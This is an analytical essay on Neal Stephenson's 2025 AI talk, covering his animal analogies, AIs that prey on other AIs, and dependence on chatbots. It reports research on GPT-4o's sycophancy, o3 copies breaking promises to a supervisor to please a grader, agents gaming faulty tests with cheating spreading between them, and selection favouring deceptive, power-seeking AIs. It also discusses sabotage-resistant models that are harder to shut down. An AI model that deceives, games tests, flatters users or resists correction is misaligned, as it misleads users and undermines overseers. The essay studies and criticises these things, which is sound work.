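# Neal Stephenson's "Remarks on AI from NZ"

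## What is "Remarks on AI from NZ", and where did it come from?

"Remarks on AI from NZ" is a short essay on artificial intelligence by the American novelist Neal Stephenson, who published it in his newsletter on 15 May 2025. It began as a ten-minute talk he gave in New Zealand the week before. Stephenson compares AI systems with the animals people already live among, proposes setting some AIs to attack others, and says his main worry at present is that people lose abilities by depending on AI.

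Stephenson writes science fiction and historical novels, including *Snow Crash* (1992), for which he coined the word "metaverse". His novel most relevant to the essay is *The Diamond Age* (1995), which centres on the Primer, a book that talks to a young girl, teaches her and adapts to the way she learns. Interviewers now ask him whether chatbots are turning into the Primer. Stephenson says his newsletter, *Graphomane*, is mostly about where technology and art meet, and he discloses there that he has a financial interest in some of the projects he describes.

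### A private panel

The talk opened a panel discussion on AI at a private event. Stephenson explains in *Remarks on AI from NZ* that the organisers asked for big-picture ideas so that the discussion would not get stuck on fast-changing news. He saw his job as getting people to think and talk, rather than delivering a "heavy ex cathedra statement", which he says he is "not really qualified to do anyway".

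Stephenson has been similarly modest before. In October 2024, the economist Tyler Cowen told him that a reader thought he predicted the future better than almost anyone. Stephenson replied, in Conversations with Tyler's *Neal Stephenson on History, Spycraft, and American-Soviet Parallels* (2024), that a science fiction novel throws out many vaguely described inventions, and that people generously forget the ones that never arrive. His disclaimer in the essay deserves the same weight, because he cites no studies there and most of his arguments are analogies offered to start a conversation.

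The event ran under the Chatham House Rule, which lets participants use what they hear but not reveal who said it or who else attended. Stephenson interpreted the rule a little more strictly and felt free to repeat only his own words. Readers therefore have his lightly edited opening remarks and one digression of his from the discussion that followed, but nothing anyone else said. They also don't know who was in the audience. It may have included some officials, because Stephenson remarks that probably nobody in the room could carry out his plan for AIs that attack AIs, and asks what policy makers could do instead.

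Stephenson begins with large language models, which are AI systems trained on very large amounts of text to continue and produce text, such as the models behind ChatGPT. He compares their arrival with the hydrogen bomb tests of the 1950s. He then turns to animals as intelligences that people have always lived with, and sorts them by how much people matter to them, how well they understand human minds, and how dangerous they are. He expects different AIs to resemble lapdogs, sheepdogs, ravens, dragonflies or worse. Since competition stops any one species from taking over in nature, he suggests building AIs that prey on other AIs. Next, he applies the media theorist Marshall McLuhan's warning that every technology which extends a human ability also cuts something off to students who hand their work to ChatGPT, and recommends handwritten exams in supervised classrooms. He closes with the digression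 from the panel discussion, which is about eyelash mites that live off humans without knowing that humans exist.

### What he had said about AI before

By then Stephenson had been commenting on generative AI (systems that produce text, images or video on request) for more than two years, mostly with distaste. In March 2023 he said on CoinDesk's television programme that his view of AI "depends on how it's used", and his complaint was about creative work. He said that someone who looks at a painting or reads a book is in a kind of communion with an artist who made thousands of small decisions, and he called a decision that comes out of an algorithm "simply not interesting". The headline of CoinDesk's *Neal Stephenson Says AI-Generated ChatGPT Is 'Simply Not Interesting'* (2023) is broader than that remark.

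At about the same time, he also told the Financial Times that the output of generative AI was "hollow and uninteresting". In *Neal Stephenson's AI Predictions*, an interview for The Atlantic, Wong (2024) asked him whether he still thought so. Stephenson said he had probably been thinking of image generators. He objected that they profit from the uncredited work of thousands of human artists, and that their early enthusiasts flooded the internet with pictures that nobody had exercised any judgment over.

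He was warmer about a start-up he had worked with, which made AI characters for video games. He was fascinated by the models' tendency to make things up, which is welcome in a game but a defect in a legal brief that cites invented cases. He thought it was a defect in teaching too, because a language model cannot determine whether its plausible sentences are true. He described a chatbot to Wong as "a statistics engine that creates sentences that sound accurate". Even so, in early 2024 he compared the technology to the transistor just after its invention, when people could buy a transistor radio and had no idea what else was coming.

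In his conversation with Cowen that October, Stephenson added an economic argument. If a short program can produce a million more novels like the one in your hand, supply is infinite and the value of each falls to zero, however well it reads. He also complained that language models got arithmetic wrong with complete confidence, which was a fair criticism of many models at the time but is not true of today's leading ones.

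Some of this carries over into the essay. Stephenson still calls chatbots "the least interesting AIs", and he was using AI-enhanced software in a project of his own when he wrote that. But he says less about art, mentioning graphic artists only in passing, and his worry about education has changed. In 2024 he doubted that chatbots could teach, because they made things up, and he told Conversations with Tyler that he knew of few people who went to a language model for lessons. Seven months later he complained that students used ChatGPT for everything. Better models ease the earlier worry but make the later one worse, because students are more tempted to let a reliable chatbot do their homework.

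### Chatbots and hydrogen bombs

The nuclear comparison that opens the talk came out of Stephenson's reading. He was writing *Bomb Light*, a series of historical novels about the physics and politics that led to the atomic bomb; the first, *Polostan*, appeared in 2024. He told Cowen he had become fascinated by the decade before the bomb, when physicists were working out the structure of matter with fairly simple experiments and only a few people understood how much depended on it. Cowen also asked him whether AI secrets would leak as atomic secrets had, and Stephenson said he hadn't thought about it before. The nuclear comparison he made in May 2025 was on a different point.

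To the average person in 1945, nuclear weapons seemed to come from nowhere, but physicists had been researching nuclear processes for decades. James Chadwick had discovered the neutron in 1932, and some useful nuclear products were already on sale. The bomb drew the world's attention to an obscure science and made physicists important. The arms race followed, with its films of mushroom clouds over the Pacific, and explosions began to look like the only use for nuclear science. Yet the public also had radium watch dials that glowed in the dark, X-rays that let doctors diagnose without cutting, and treatments for cancer, all of which seemed more useful and much less frightening.

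Stephenson compares large language models, and the image and video generators that also respond to prompts, to the atomic bomb. They too surprised a public that had not followed the research. A graphic artist who sees their career about to vanish "under an AI mushroom cloud" may well dislike the entire field and never learn that AI has less obvious and more beneficial uses.

Several of the historical details are wrong. Stephenson describes the United States and the Soviet Union as outdoing each other "in the obliteration of South Pacific atolls", but the Soviet Union tested its bombs on its own territory, mainly in Kazakhstan and on the Arctic islands of Novaya Zemlya. The United States did test hydrogen bombs on Pacific atolls in the 1950s, at Bikini and Enewetak, but these are north of the equator and more than 5,000 kilometres from New Zealand, too far away to be called its back yard.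 There is also an error in the physics, since X-rays come from electrons, not the nucleus. These mistakes don't affect the argument, which depends on what people saw in the newsreels, not on where the tests took place.

The watch dials are a more serious problem. In American factories of the 1910s and 1920s, the young women who painted the dials shaped their brushes to a point with their lips and swallowed radium each time. Many developed anaemia, decaying jawbones or bone cancer, and some died. Stephenson uses the dials as one of his three examples of a benign nuclear product, but the poisonings were notorious some twenty years before the first hydrogen bomb.

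Stephenson's claim about attention still holds. People can equate a field with its most spectacular product, and those who judge the field by that product will misjudge the rest. The example of radium doesn't contradict this. But Stephenson also wants the less visible uses to be the better ones, and radium watch dials are evidence against that, because the harm went on for years partly because the dials looked so harmless. A less visible use of AI may be beneficial, as radium was in cancer treatment, or harmful, as it was in watch dials, so each use has to be examined individually.

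The essay gives no example of a beneficial AI that the mushroom cloud hides, and it would help if it did. His earlier interviews supply two. He described to Wong a system that would learn how a particular child thinks and pick the explanation of Pythagoras's theorem that suits that child from the thousands that exist. He discussed self-driving cars with Cowen, which can learn from video of imaginary streets that a game engine generates cheaply. Both times he insisted that these were different kinds of AI from a large language model, and his bomb comparison depends on that distinction.

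By the end of the talk, Stephenson worries most about people losing abilities because a chatbot does the work for them. This harm builds up in small doses through daily use of something convenient, so the radium dial is a better comparison for it than the bomb.

He has kept writing about the period. *D: Heavy Water*, the second *Bomb Light* novel, came out on 13 October 2026. It covers the early part of the Second World War and, according to Reason's *The untold story behind the race for the atomic bomb* (2026), a secret mission to keep a crucial ingredient for atomic weapons away from the Nazis. On publication day, Stephenson discussed the book and AI in a public interview with Zander Rose for the series Wide Margins. In *When Technology Outruns Its Institutions*, Rose (2026) recounts that they talked about Stephenson's fascination with ages of "heroic engineering" and their parallels with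 the present, and that the running theme was control over who gets to shape a technology while it is advancing.

That lesson differs from the one in the essay, which uses nuclear history to illustrate what the public notices. The lesson about control also seems sturdier, because it doesn't depend on the less noticed uses of a science being safe. It can account for the dial painters, whom neither their employers nor the state protected in time.

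### How the essay spread

Bloggers and technology sites picked up the essay within days and tended to focus on different parts. A link blog quoted the line about hydrogen bomb tests. On 18 May the software developer Simon Willison posted the passage on augmentation and amputation. His extract (Willison, 2025) begins with the billions of people who suddenly have AI and ends with the possibility that a generation of students may become "mental weaklings". TidBITS's *From Animals to AI* (2025), written for Apple users, appeared two days later and took its headline from the comparison with animals.

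Boing Boing's *Could advanced AI turn us into eyelash mites* (2025) took its headline from an aside in the panel discussion. Stephenson had offered the mites only as a possible model for the human future if AI turned out to be everything its "most fervent believers" expect. Boing Boing also strengthened his point about students, writing that we are already breeding a generation of mental weaklings, when he had written that "we may end up with" one.

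The technology news site The Register emphasized the fighting, with a headline saying Stephenson wanted "AIs fighting AIs so those most fit to live with us survive". The Register added the second half of that headline. Stephenson hoped that competition would keep any single AI from becoming dominant, but he did not claim that the winners would be those best suited to living with humans. *Hackernews posts about Neal Stephenson*, on facts.dev, lists both the article and the essay as submissions by users of the forum Hacker News.

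## What does comparing AI systems with animals explain?

People wonder what it would be like to share the world with nonhuman intelligences. Stephenson answers that they always have, because they live among animals. He grants that people are mostly right to think of animals as less intelligent than themselves, but he thinks it more useful to see animals as having different kinds of intelligence, because they evolved to do different things. Ravens and crows are remarkably clever for the size of their brains. Dragonflies have hunted other insects for hundreds of millions of years and are superb at it. A sheepdog herds sheep better than any person can, and a bat navigates in the dark by sound.

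Stephenson overstates the bat example when he says that people can't even begin to understand how bats echolocate. Biologists worked out the basics around 1940, and some blind people get around by clicking their tongues and listening for the echoes. His general point still holds, since hardly anyone can do what a bat does and people live alongside bats without much trouble.

### The three axes

Stephenson suggests plotting these intelligences on three axes. The first is how much people matter to the animal. He puts dragonflies at the low end, guessing that a dragonfly sees a person as a person sees a cloud formation, as something huge, slow and usually too far away to matter. An octopus in the deep ocean may be highly intelligent yet never come within miles of a person. Ravens and crows are about midway because they can recognise individual people, for which there is good evidence. After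 biologists at the University of Washington trapped crows while wearing a rubber caveman mask, crows spent years scolding anyone who wore it. Cows and sheep are further along, since they depend on people for food and protection, although a horse that jumps the fence can survive in the wild. Lapdogs are at the far end, and Stephenson thinks they wouldn't last ten minutes there.

The second axis is how well the animal can work out what people think, feel or want. Psychologists call this kind of ability theory of mind. Stephenson compares wolves and dogs, which have nearly the same DNA and many of the same social habits. He says a wolf sees a person only as an edible animal that might be dangerous, while a trained dog can be almost painfully aware of its owner's moods and wishes. This contrast is a little too sharp, because hand-raised wolves can learn to follow a pointing finger.

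Danger is the third axis. Big predators kill people easily, but a horse is heavy and strong enough to kill someone by accident, by crushing them against a wall or a tree. Swarming animals each do a little damage and kill as a group.

Stephenson doesn't place any one animal on all three axes. The table does, with guesses in italics where he leaves a gap.

| Animal | How much people matter to it | Understanding of human minds | Danger to people |
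|---|---|---|---|
| Dragonfly | Not at all | *None* | *None* |
| Hornets | Not at all | *None* | Can kill as a swarm |
| Raven | Somewhat | Some | *Slight* |
| Wolf | *Somewhat* | Very little | *Can kill* |
| Horse | A good deal, but it can live without them | *Some* | Can kill by accident |
| Sheep | Greatly | *Little* | *Slight* |
| Sheepdog | *Greatly* | *Great, once trained* | *Some* |
| Lapdog | Completely | Great | *Slight* |

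How dangerous an animal is has little to do with how friendly it is or how much it knows about people. Dragonflies and hornets both know nothing about people, but only hornets can kill a person. An AI's friendliness or ignorance of people is therefore a poor guide to how much harm it can do.

### The animals' AI counterparts

Stephenson compares ChatGPT and similar chatbots to lapdogs, because they are closely attuned to people and exist to make their lives easier. He expects AIs like sheepdogs, which do useful things that people can't do themselves, to be more interesting and to matter more in the long run. He also expects some AIs to be like ravens, which know about people but don't care about them, and others to be like dragonflies, which don't know that people exist.

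Stephenson names no AI system for any of these last three. His axes also don't measure usefulness, which is what makes an AI a sheepdog. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, would be a good candidate for a sheepdog because it does in minutes what used to take a laboratory months or years. But it has no information about people, which puts it beside the dragonfly on the first two axes.

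Stephenson is more precise about how AIs might hurt people. They might do it inadvertently (like a horse), deliberately (like a bear), or without knowing that people exist (like hornets driven into a frenzy by pheromones). A self-driving car that hits a pedestrian it failed to detect is like the horse. Trading programs behaved like the hornets on 6 May 2010, when they reacted to one another's sales and helped push American share prices down by about 9%. Most prices recovered the same afternoon. Neither case requires malice, so even people who are sure that software can't be malicious have reason to worry about it.

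### The flattering lapdog

Stephenson mentioned that one chatbot had been heavily criticized in the week before his talk for being "nauseatingly sycophantic". Sycophancy is an AI system's tendency to flatter users or agree with them instead of being accurate. He didn't name the chatbot, but it was almost certainly OpenAI's ChatGPT. OpenAI finished releasing an update to the underlying model, GPT-4o, on 25 April 2025, withdrew it from 28 April and published a long explanation on 2 May, shortly before the talk.

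In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), its longer account, explains how this happened. OpenAI trains a model partly by scoring its replies and adjusting it to produce more replies that score well. The update added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, which can favour agreeable replies. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main score, which had been limiting sycophancy. Some expert testers said that the new version felt slightly off. But OpenAI had no test for sycophancy, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it, so the company released it.

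The lapdog comparison explains the cause of AI sycophancy better than its effects. People bred lapdogs by keeping the ones that pleased them, and users' thumbs-up clicks shaped GPT-4o in a similar way. But according to OpenAI, the model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, which raised concerns about mental health and emotional over-reliance. A lapdog can't talk its owner into anything. The horse, bear and hornet comparisons don't fit this harm either, because it comes from the system's success at pleasing the person it talks to. Stephenson treats sycophancy as an irritation, and so overlooks a danger in lapdog-like AI, the kind that interests him least.

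### A personal agent on the three axes

Newer products combine traits of several of the animals Stephenson compares AI systems to. In September 2026 OpenAI launched Dots, personal AI agents that carry out tasks as well as answer questions. Fried (2026) reported in *Meet OpenAI's "dots"* that a user gives a dot a goal and limits what it may do alone. The dot works in the background on its own cloud computer and contacts the user when it needs attention or more detail. Dots can browse the web, send emails and make purchases, depending on which accounts the user connects. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* that dots cost at least $100 a month until 2 December, when OpenAI added them to its $20 plan.

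Dots are as attentive to their users as lapdogs. OpenAI promises in *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* (2026) that they will learn what matters to their users and find ways to help before anyone asks. Dots also work like sheepdogs, though mostly at jobs that people could do themselves but don't get round to. In one of OpenAI's examples, a dot notices that a television the user bought a few weeks ago now costs $300 less, checks the shop's price-match policy and starts a refund request once the user approves.

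How dangerous a dot is depends on what its user lets it do. When Voorhees (2026) tried one for *OpenAI's Dots*, it could at first use only its own virtual computer, and it asked for permission whenever a task required another tool. He found the requests natural and grew comfortable with allowing more. Unlike a horse, which is naturally strong, a dot becomes more powerful with each permission it is given. Once it has an email account and a way to pay, a dot that misunderstands an instruction could send a private document to the wrong person or spend money its user needed. OpenAI tries to prevent this by letting users set rules and, as it explains in *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026), by running a separate check before a dot acts.

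Dots also show that the first axis is ambiguous. It measures how much "we" matter to an intelligence, as if all people had the same interests. A dot works for one user but also emails other people, who may matter less to it, just as a guard dog can be devoted to its owner and still bite the postman.

### Attentive to whom?

An AI that is good at working out what someone wants may not be serving its user. During training, an automated grader scores much of what a model produces, and the model may learn to aim for high scores from the grader. As long as the grader rewards what users and developers want, nobody can tell from the model's behaviour whether it is following them or the grader. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, found a way to tell the difference. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of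 its training, made two copies of each, and trained the copies further on invented documents, such as news articles and textbooks. One copy in each pair learned that the grader rewards finishing a task at all costs while OpenAI's leaders want honesty, and the other learned the reverse.

In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool that it needed to complete its coding task. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) reports results for two copies of a version from late in training. The copy that had learned that the grader rewards finished tasks broke its promise 87% of the time, and the copy that had learned that the grader rewards honesty broke it 9% of the time. With an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%, so the model became much more sensitive to the grader as training went on. In a separate example, a user asked for a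 random odd number while a stray block of data indicated that a grader was rewarding even ones, and the model answered 4.

These versions of o3 had received no safety training, and Højmark and colleagues limit their claims to the kinds of task they tested, mostly coding. The results therefore don't show that Dots, which run on much later models, behave this way. A grader is a scoring program, so predicting what it rewards isn't quite the same as understanding a human mind. But the experiment does show that an AI can be good at working out what is wanted of it without sharing its users' aims, a distinction that owners rarely need to make with a lapdog.

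Stephenson's first axis combines awareness of people, dependence on them, and concern for them. Dragonflies are at the bottom because they aren't aware of people, and lapdogs are at the top because they depend on them. When he turns to AI, he adds concern, since the raven-like systems know about people but "basically don't care about us". His example of eyelash mites shows why these should be separate, because the mites depend on people even more completely than lapdogs do but aren't aware of them. Today's AI systems all depend on people for electricity and repairs, so if dependence were the test, all of them, including AlphaFold, would be lapdogs. People most need to know whether a powerful AI cares what happens to them, and its position on this axis doesn't show this.

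### Objections from readers

Some readers doubted that animals were the right comparison. One, who works on AI in Silicon Valley, commented under Stephenson's essay that today's AIs are "mounds of lifeless floating point numbers" that twitch when electricity passes through them and then lie still, like the dead frogs in Luigi Galvani's experiments. The commenter couldn't see how such systems would come to respond to evolutionary pressure, just as a very accurate weather forecasting system wouldn't turn into a rain cloud. Another reader argued that animals are intelligent because they must act to survive, while an AI loses nothing if it stops computing.

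Stephenson's scheme can answer much of this objection. Its axes describe how an intelligence relates to people, and an intelligence can be placed on them without having a will to live. Training also exerts selective pressure without any struggle for survival. Users' clicks favoured flattering replies from GPT-4o, and o3's training apparently favoured attention to the grader. The objection is stronger against relying on instincts that people developed by living with animals. Hikers can roughly predict what a bear will do because they know that it wants food and will defend its cubs. People don't have that knowledge of an AI, whose aims depend on its training and may not be the ones its developers intended.

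On TidBITS, the commenter C J warned against both zoomorphism (treating AI as an animal) and anthropomorphism (treating it as a person). C J pointed out that AI improves through better chips and more parallel processing, while living things evolve, and predicted that people would need completely new skills to deal with AI. The difference in origin matters little to the axes, since two intelligences can arise in different ways and still treat people alike. But C J is right about the skills. When ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, OpenAI changed its temperament in two days and then took about another day to change it back. No breeder could change the world's lapdogs that quickly. Someone who knows a dog well can usually trust it for life, but people will have to keep checking an AI that its maker can alter overnight.

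### The missing axis

The most serious omission from Stephenson's axes is a measure of how capable an intelligence is overall. He takes some comfort from the "stable position in the ecosystem" that people have established among so many other intelligences. They owe much of that position to being better than any other animal at planning, making tools and passing on what they learn. The arrangement has often been disastrous for the animals. New Zealand, where he was speaking, was once home to the moa, a family of flightless birds, the largest of which stood taller than a person. Polynesian settlers arrived in about 1300 and hunted them to extinction within roughly 150 years. The settlers killed the birds for food rather than out of hatred, and the moa had no defence against them.

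If AIs become generally more capable than people, people will be in the position of the animals, and their safety will depend heavily on whether the AIs care about them. Stephenson considers this possibility when he compares people to eyelash mites, living comfortably on the by-products of AIs that are "infinitely smarter and more powerful". But the mites are safe because they are too small to be worth removing, whereas people use land, water and electricity on a scale that would be hard to overlook. He looks to competition for protection against dangerous AIs.

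## Would competition among AIs keep people safe?

Stephenson bases his answer on nature, where he says competition stops any one species from dominating completely. People can train AIs to fight and defeat other AIs, so they could create the same competition among them. A varied population of AIs with enemies would be healthier, and by implication safer for people, than one "potential superpredator" raised in a sealed petri dish with its every need met. He offers this only as a hope, but he extends it even to AIs that could hurt people.

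His example is *Tyrannosaurus rex*, which had to worry about being gored in the belly by a Triceratops, and probably about parasites, infections and food shortages too. Most of these threats are something other than competition, so the example shows only that every animal runs into limits of some kind. That claim is weaker but easier to defend. AIs are also limited by things such as the supply of chips, electricity and money, but their owners spend billions of dollars raising those limits. Dinosaurs had no such help, so the petri dish is a fair comparison in this respect.

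### Predator AI

Stephenson says that if he had the time and knew more about how AIs work, he would build AIs solely to prey on existing models. They would feed the models false data, interrupt their power supplies, discourage their investors and get in their way however they could. He says he would do this because he believes everything should have to compete, not out of malice. He admits that his audience probably couldn't carry out the plan, then moves on to education and doesn't return to the idea.

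Some tools already feed false data to the crawlers that collect AI training material. The other two tactics are harder to defend. Cutting the power to a data centre is sabotage, and it would also disrupt any hospital or bank that relied on the same building. Frightening off investors means manipulating people. An AI that could do both would be one of the dangerous AIs that Stephenson hopes to keep in check.

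Hunger also would not limit a predator AI as it does a real predator. Lynx that eat too many hares go hungry, their numbers fall, and the hares recover. A predator AI gets no energy from the models it cripples. Its builder pays the electricity bill whether or not any prey remains, so nothing brings the two populations back towards a balance.

The attacks could also change the surviving models for the worse. If models were constantly attacked, developers would favour those that kept running through power cuts and resisted interference. But people may one day have good reason to switch off or correct an AI, and that could be harder with a model built to withstand sabotage.

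### Rivals under rules

David Brin, another American science fiction writer, has argued for competition among AIs for much longer. In *Ah, the Unabomber*, he credits competition in science, markets, democracy, courts and sport with freeing people from rule by kings and priests, because rivals expose one another's cheating. He thinks programming compulsory ethics into AIs will never work, and would rather keep them "skeptically competitive with each other". Foresight Institute's *Mind Children* links the general idea with Brin but traces it further back, to the roboticist Hans Moravec, whose 1988 book has the same title.

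In Reason's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Brin proposes that people reward AIs, perhaps with electricity or memory space, for pointing out faults that no human could catch in rival AIs. Each AI would need a separate identity, and people would ask for its ID before doing business with it, so that it could build or lose a reputation. He compares these AIs to lawyers, very clever predators whom people already use against other lawyers.

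A lawyer attacks the other side's case, not its power supply. A judge applies rules of evidence, and the losing lawyer goes on to other cases. An AI in Brin's system would gain by finding a real fault, so a well-behaved AI would have less to fear than a badly behaved one. Stephenson's predator would attack both alike and give neither any reason to behave better. Brin (2026) even uses "predatory" as a criticism in *Contemplating Artificial Intelligence*, where he complains that Wall Street makes its high-speed trading programs predatory, amoral, secretive and insatiable. He also insists that someone has to make the rules, because competitive systems quickly fail without them.

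Brin's proposal is the better of the two, but people may be poor judges of disputes between AIs. A court works because the judge can follow both lawyers. If one AI accuses another of a fault that no person can detect, people will struggle to tell whether the accusation is true. Brin also warns that AIs able to split and merge at will might not remain sincere rivals. In part of his essay, he addresses the powerful AIs of the future directly. He hopes they will look out at an apparently empty universe, conclude that civilisations under a single controlling power stagnate, and decide to keep both rivals and people around. By that stage the AIs would be choosing the rules, and human safety would depend on whether they accepted his argument.

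### A balance for whom?

Even a perfect balance among AIs might do little to protect people. A balance of nature doesn't protect any particular species, let alone any particular animal. *T. rex* never achieved complete dominance, but it still killed Triceratops. Zebra herds can hold steady for decades while lions eat zebras every day.

Humans are an obvious exception to Stephenson's premise, too. Competition from bears and wolves didn't stop people from becoming dominant, and together with their livestock they now outweigh all the world's wild mammals by more than ten to one. AI companies are trying to build the same abilities that made this possible. If we can learn anything about very capable AIs from the analogy with nature, the human case is the most relevant, and it suggests that a sufficiently intelligent newcomer can escape the usual limits.

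### What competition selects for

Dan Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, goes further and argues that competition would make AIs worse. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, an American research organisation. He starts from the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection: individuals must differ, later versions must resemble earlier ones, and some variants must spread faster than others. AI models meet these conditions, which don't require DNA. Web browsers meet them too, since developers build new versions on old ones and users abandon those that work badly, as they abandoned Internet Explorer.

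Hendrycks uses "selfish" to mean behaviour that helps a system spread at the expense of others, whether or not it intends anything. Suppose one company tells its AI never to break the law, and a less responsible rival tells its AI not to get caught. The rival's AI has every option the law-abiding one has, plus illegal ones. Those extra options will sometimes win it business, and other companies will copy it. Over many generations, which can be very short for software, the most influential AIs will tend to be deceptive and hungry for power, even if some developers build good ones. Stephenson expects competition to produce "a healthier result in the long run", but Hendrycks thinks it leads to these harmful traits.

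A Silicon Valley commenter on Stephenson's essay would object to both of them, doubting that today's models could come to respond to evolutionary pressure. But people can do the selecting, which is how Internet Explorer lost out without ever having to struggle for food or mates. The commenter later partly accepts this, predicting "runaway evolutionary processes" that involve either AI alone or people working with AI, and finding the combination of people and AI more frightening.

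In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tested what this selection can do by training two small language models to compete for an audience. In the sales version, a model wrote two pitches for the same product, and 20 simulated customers, each with a different personality, commented on them and chose one. El and Zou then trained the model on the winning pitches, and in one variant also on the customers' comments. They did the same with election messages and social media posts, and used another AI model to check the results for falsehoods and other harmful content.

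The trained models generally won more often, but harmful content increased in nine of the ten combinations of model and type of harm, even though the models were instructed to stay truthful. El and Zou emphasise relative increases, which make the effect look larger than it was. For example, a 14% rise in misleading sales pitches was an increase from 2.3% of pitches to 2.6%. The largest change was in one model's social media posts, where the share containing disinformation rose from 1.7% to 4.8%. The other model's posts became more accurate. The effects were modest and the models were small, but this was a single round of training, and companies have a strong incentive to run many.

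Lying doesn't always help an AI compete. *Evolving Deception* (2026) describes AI agents that bid against one another for work. They deceived readily without any encouragement, but when the instructions explicitly allowed deception, they lied more without winning more bids. Competition rewards whatever wins, which depends on the contest. Chess programs have competed for half a century and have only got better at chess, because nobody can win a game by lying about the position. Hendrycks's argument is therefore strongest where cheating helps and is hard to detect, as in much of business and politics. A free-for-all among predator AIs would be worse, because it would have no rules against cheating.

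### Can AIs police one another?

Hendrycks thinks it plausible that a group of AIs with different goals would be less risky than one very powerful AI, and he suggests that the group could band together against any member that tried to seize control. He calls such an alliance a Leviathan, after Thomas Hobbes's name for the state, and compares it to human groups resisting would-be tyrants. So he shares Stephenson's wish for many AIs, but expects protection to come from their cooperation. He acknowledges that the alliance would be useless if one AI were stronger than all the others combined, and disastrous if the AIs cooperated against people. He adds that it would be hard to keep the AIs loyal, since people would have little to offer them.

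Recent experiments show how easily bad behaviour can spread through a group. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Sumer Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 AI agents, most of them copies of one OpenAI model. Each agent had to solve a programming problem, but one of the tests was faulty, so a correct solution would always fail. The rules forbade tampering with the tests or writing code aimed at particular test cases. An agent could submit correct code and fail, stop and report the problem, or cheat by writing code that gave the wrong answer the faulty test expected.

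Only 7% of agents cheated when they worked alone. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of their teammates' code, and an automatic check marked each entry as accepted or rejected. Of the agents who saw that a teammate's cheat had been accepted, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. In another experiment, an AI reviewer read the code and rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 34% of the agents who saw them still cheated. The rejected code still showed them a way to pass the faulty test.

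Vaid also built networks of 256 agents in which each agent could see the work of six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round, and 64 planted agents stayed honest. When the honest agents kept quiet, the share of cheats among the rest reached 30% within a few rounds. When they posted warnings that the test was faulty, the share stayed at 12%. In a separate experiment with small teams, 20% of agents cheated after a warning if nobody had yet approved the cheat, but 82% did if the automatic check had already accepted it.

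These agents were teammates with no reason to compete and nothing to gain by exposing a cheat, so the experiments don't test Stephenson's predators or Brin's paid fault-finders. Rivals might report one another more eagerly, or they might copy a successful cheat even faster to avoid falling behind. But Vaid's results show that having many AIs isn't a safeguard in itself, particularly when most are copies of the same model. They also offer some support for using a variety of models. Claude Opus 5.5, the one Anthropic model in the experiments, never copied an accepted cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. A mixed population might contain enough agents like that to get cheats reported, but someone would have to act on the reports before the cheat was accepted.

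### Living like eyelash mites

In the panel discussion after his talk, Stephenson described a future in which people live off AIs, the way eyelash mites live off people, instead of competing. The mites eat dead skin at the base of the lashes, generally do no harm, and go unnoticed by most of their hosts. People might thrive in the same way on what AIs throw away in their normal operations. Boing Boing took this to mean that people might become irrelevant rather than extinct.

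Stephenson has most of the biology right. Smith, Manzano-Marín and colleagues (2022), in *Human Follicular Mites*, sequenced the DNA of *Demodex folliculorum*, which lives on the face, including in the eyelash follicles. They estimate that more than 90% of people carry follicle mites. The species is harmless to most of them but can be linked to skin disease in some. Stephenson is probably also right that the relationship between mites and people is very old, since related mites live on many other mammals.

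He leaves out what the mites have lost through this arrangement. Natural selection normally removes damaged genes. But when a host provides an animal's food and shelter, the animal no longer needs many of its genes, and damage to them builds up until they stop working. Smith and colleagues found that the mite has only 9,707 genes for making proteins, the fewest then known in any arthropod, the group that includes insects, spiders and crabs. A single muscle cell moves each segment of its legs. It has lost genes that repair DNA and protect against sunlight, and it apparently relies on its host's melatonin, a hormone, to tell night from day. It can't live away from its host. Smith and colleagues suggest that the loss of repair genes, combined with generations of inbreeding, may have put the species on the way to extinction.

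People can also harm the mites without thinking about them. The mites pass mainly from mother to child, largely through breastfeeding, and Smith and colleagues think that a child born by Caesarean section and fed only from a bottle may end up with few or none. People who live on the by-products of AIs could lose everything in the same way if the AIs found a more efficient process that left no by-products.

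The comparison has limits, since the mites lost their genes over an immense number of generations and chatbots won't change human DNA much. But skills can disappear much faster if one generation stops teaching them to the next. The mites have thrived by giving up almost every ability they don't need, which is hard to reconcile with the advice in Stephenson's opening remarks that people in a world of many intelligences must "become fit competitors ourselves" and preserve their own intelligence.

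One way to reconcile the two is to treat them as advice for different futures. If AIs remain roughly comparable to people, human skill could help people compete with them. If AIs become "infinitely smarter", as Stephenson supposes in his comparison with mites, no amount of study will make people competitive, and people's comfort will depend on what the AIs happen to leave behind. On this reading, his call for fitness makes sense only if AIs don't become as capable as their most fervent believers expect.

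In Brin's version of competition, AIs hold one another to account and people act as referees, which is a more achievable role. People wouldn't have to match the AIs' abilities, but they would need to know enough to judge the AIs' accusations against one another. They would also have to maintain that knowledge while machines did more and more of their thinking for them.

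## Does relying on AI weaken people's own abilities?

Stephenson doubts that people will maintain their mental abilities once machines can think for them, and he calls this his main worry about AI at present. He takes the idea from the media theorist Marshall McLuhan, who, he says, wrote that every augmentation is also an amputation. Billions of people now have AI systems, and Stephenson thinks these systems both extend and weaken their users far more than anything McLuhan could have imagined.

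### What McLuhan wrote

Stephenson first heard the line some twenty years earlier from a Stanford computer scientist speaking to a room full of colleagues. It seems to be a paraphrase. *A dictionary of Marshall McLuhan's quotations* (Kuhns) includes a similar passage from *Understanding Media* (1964), where McLuhan calls any invention or technology "an extension or self-amputation of our physical bodies".

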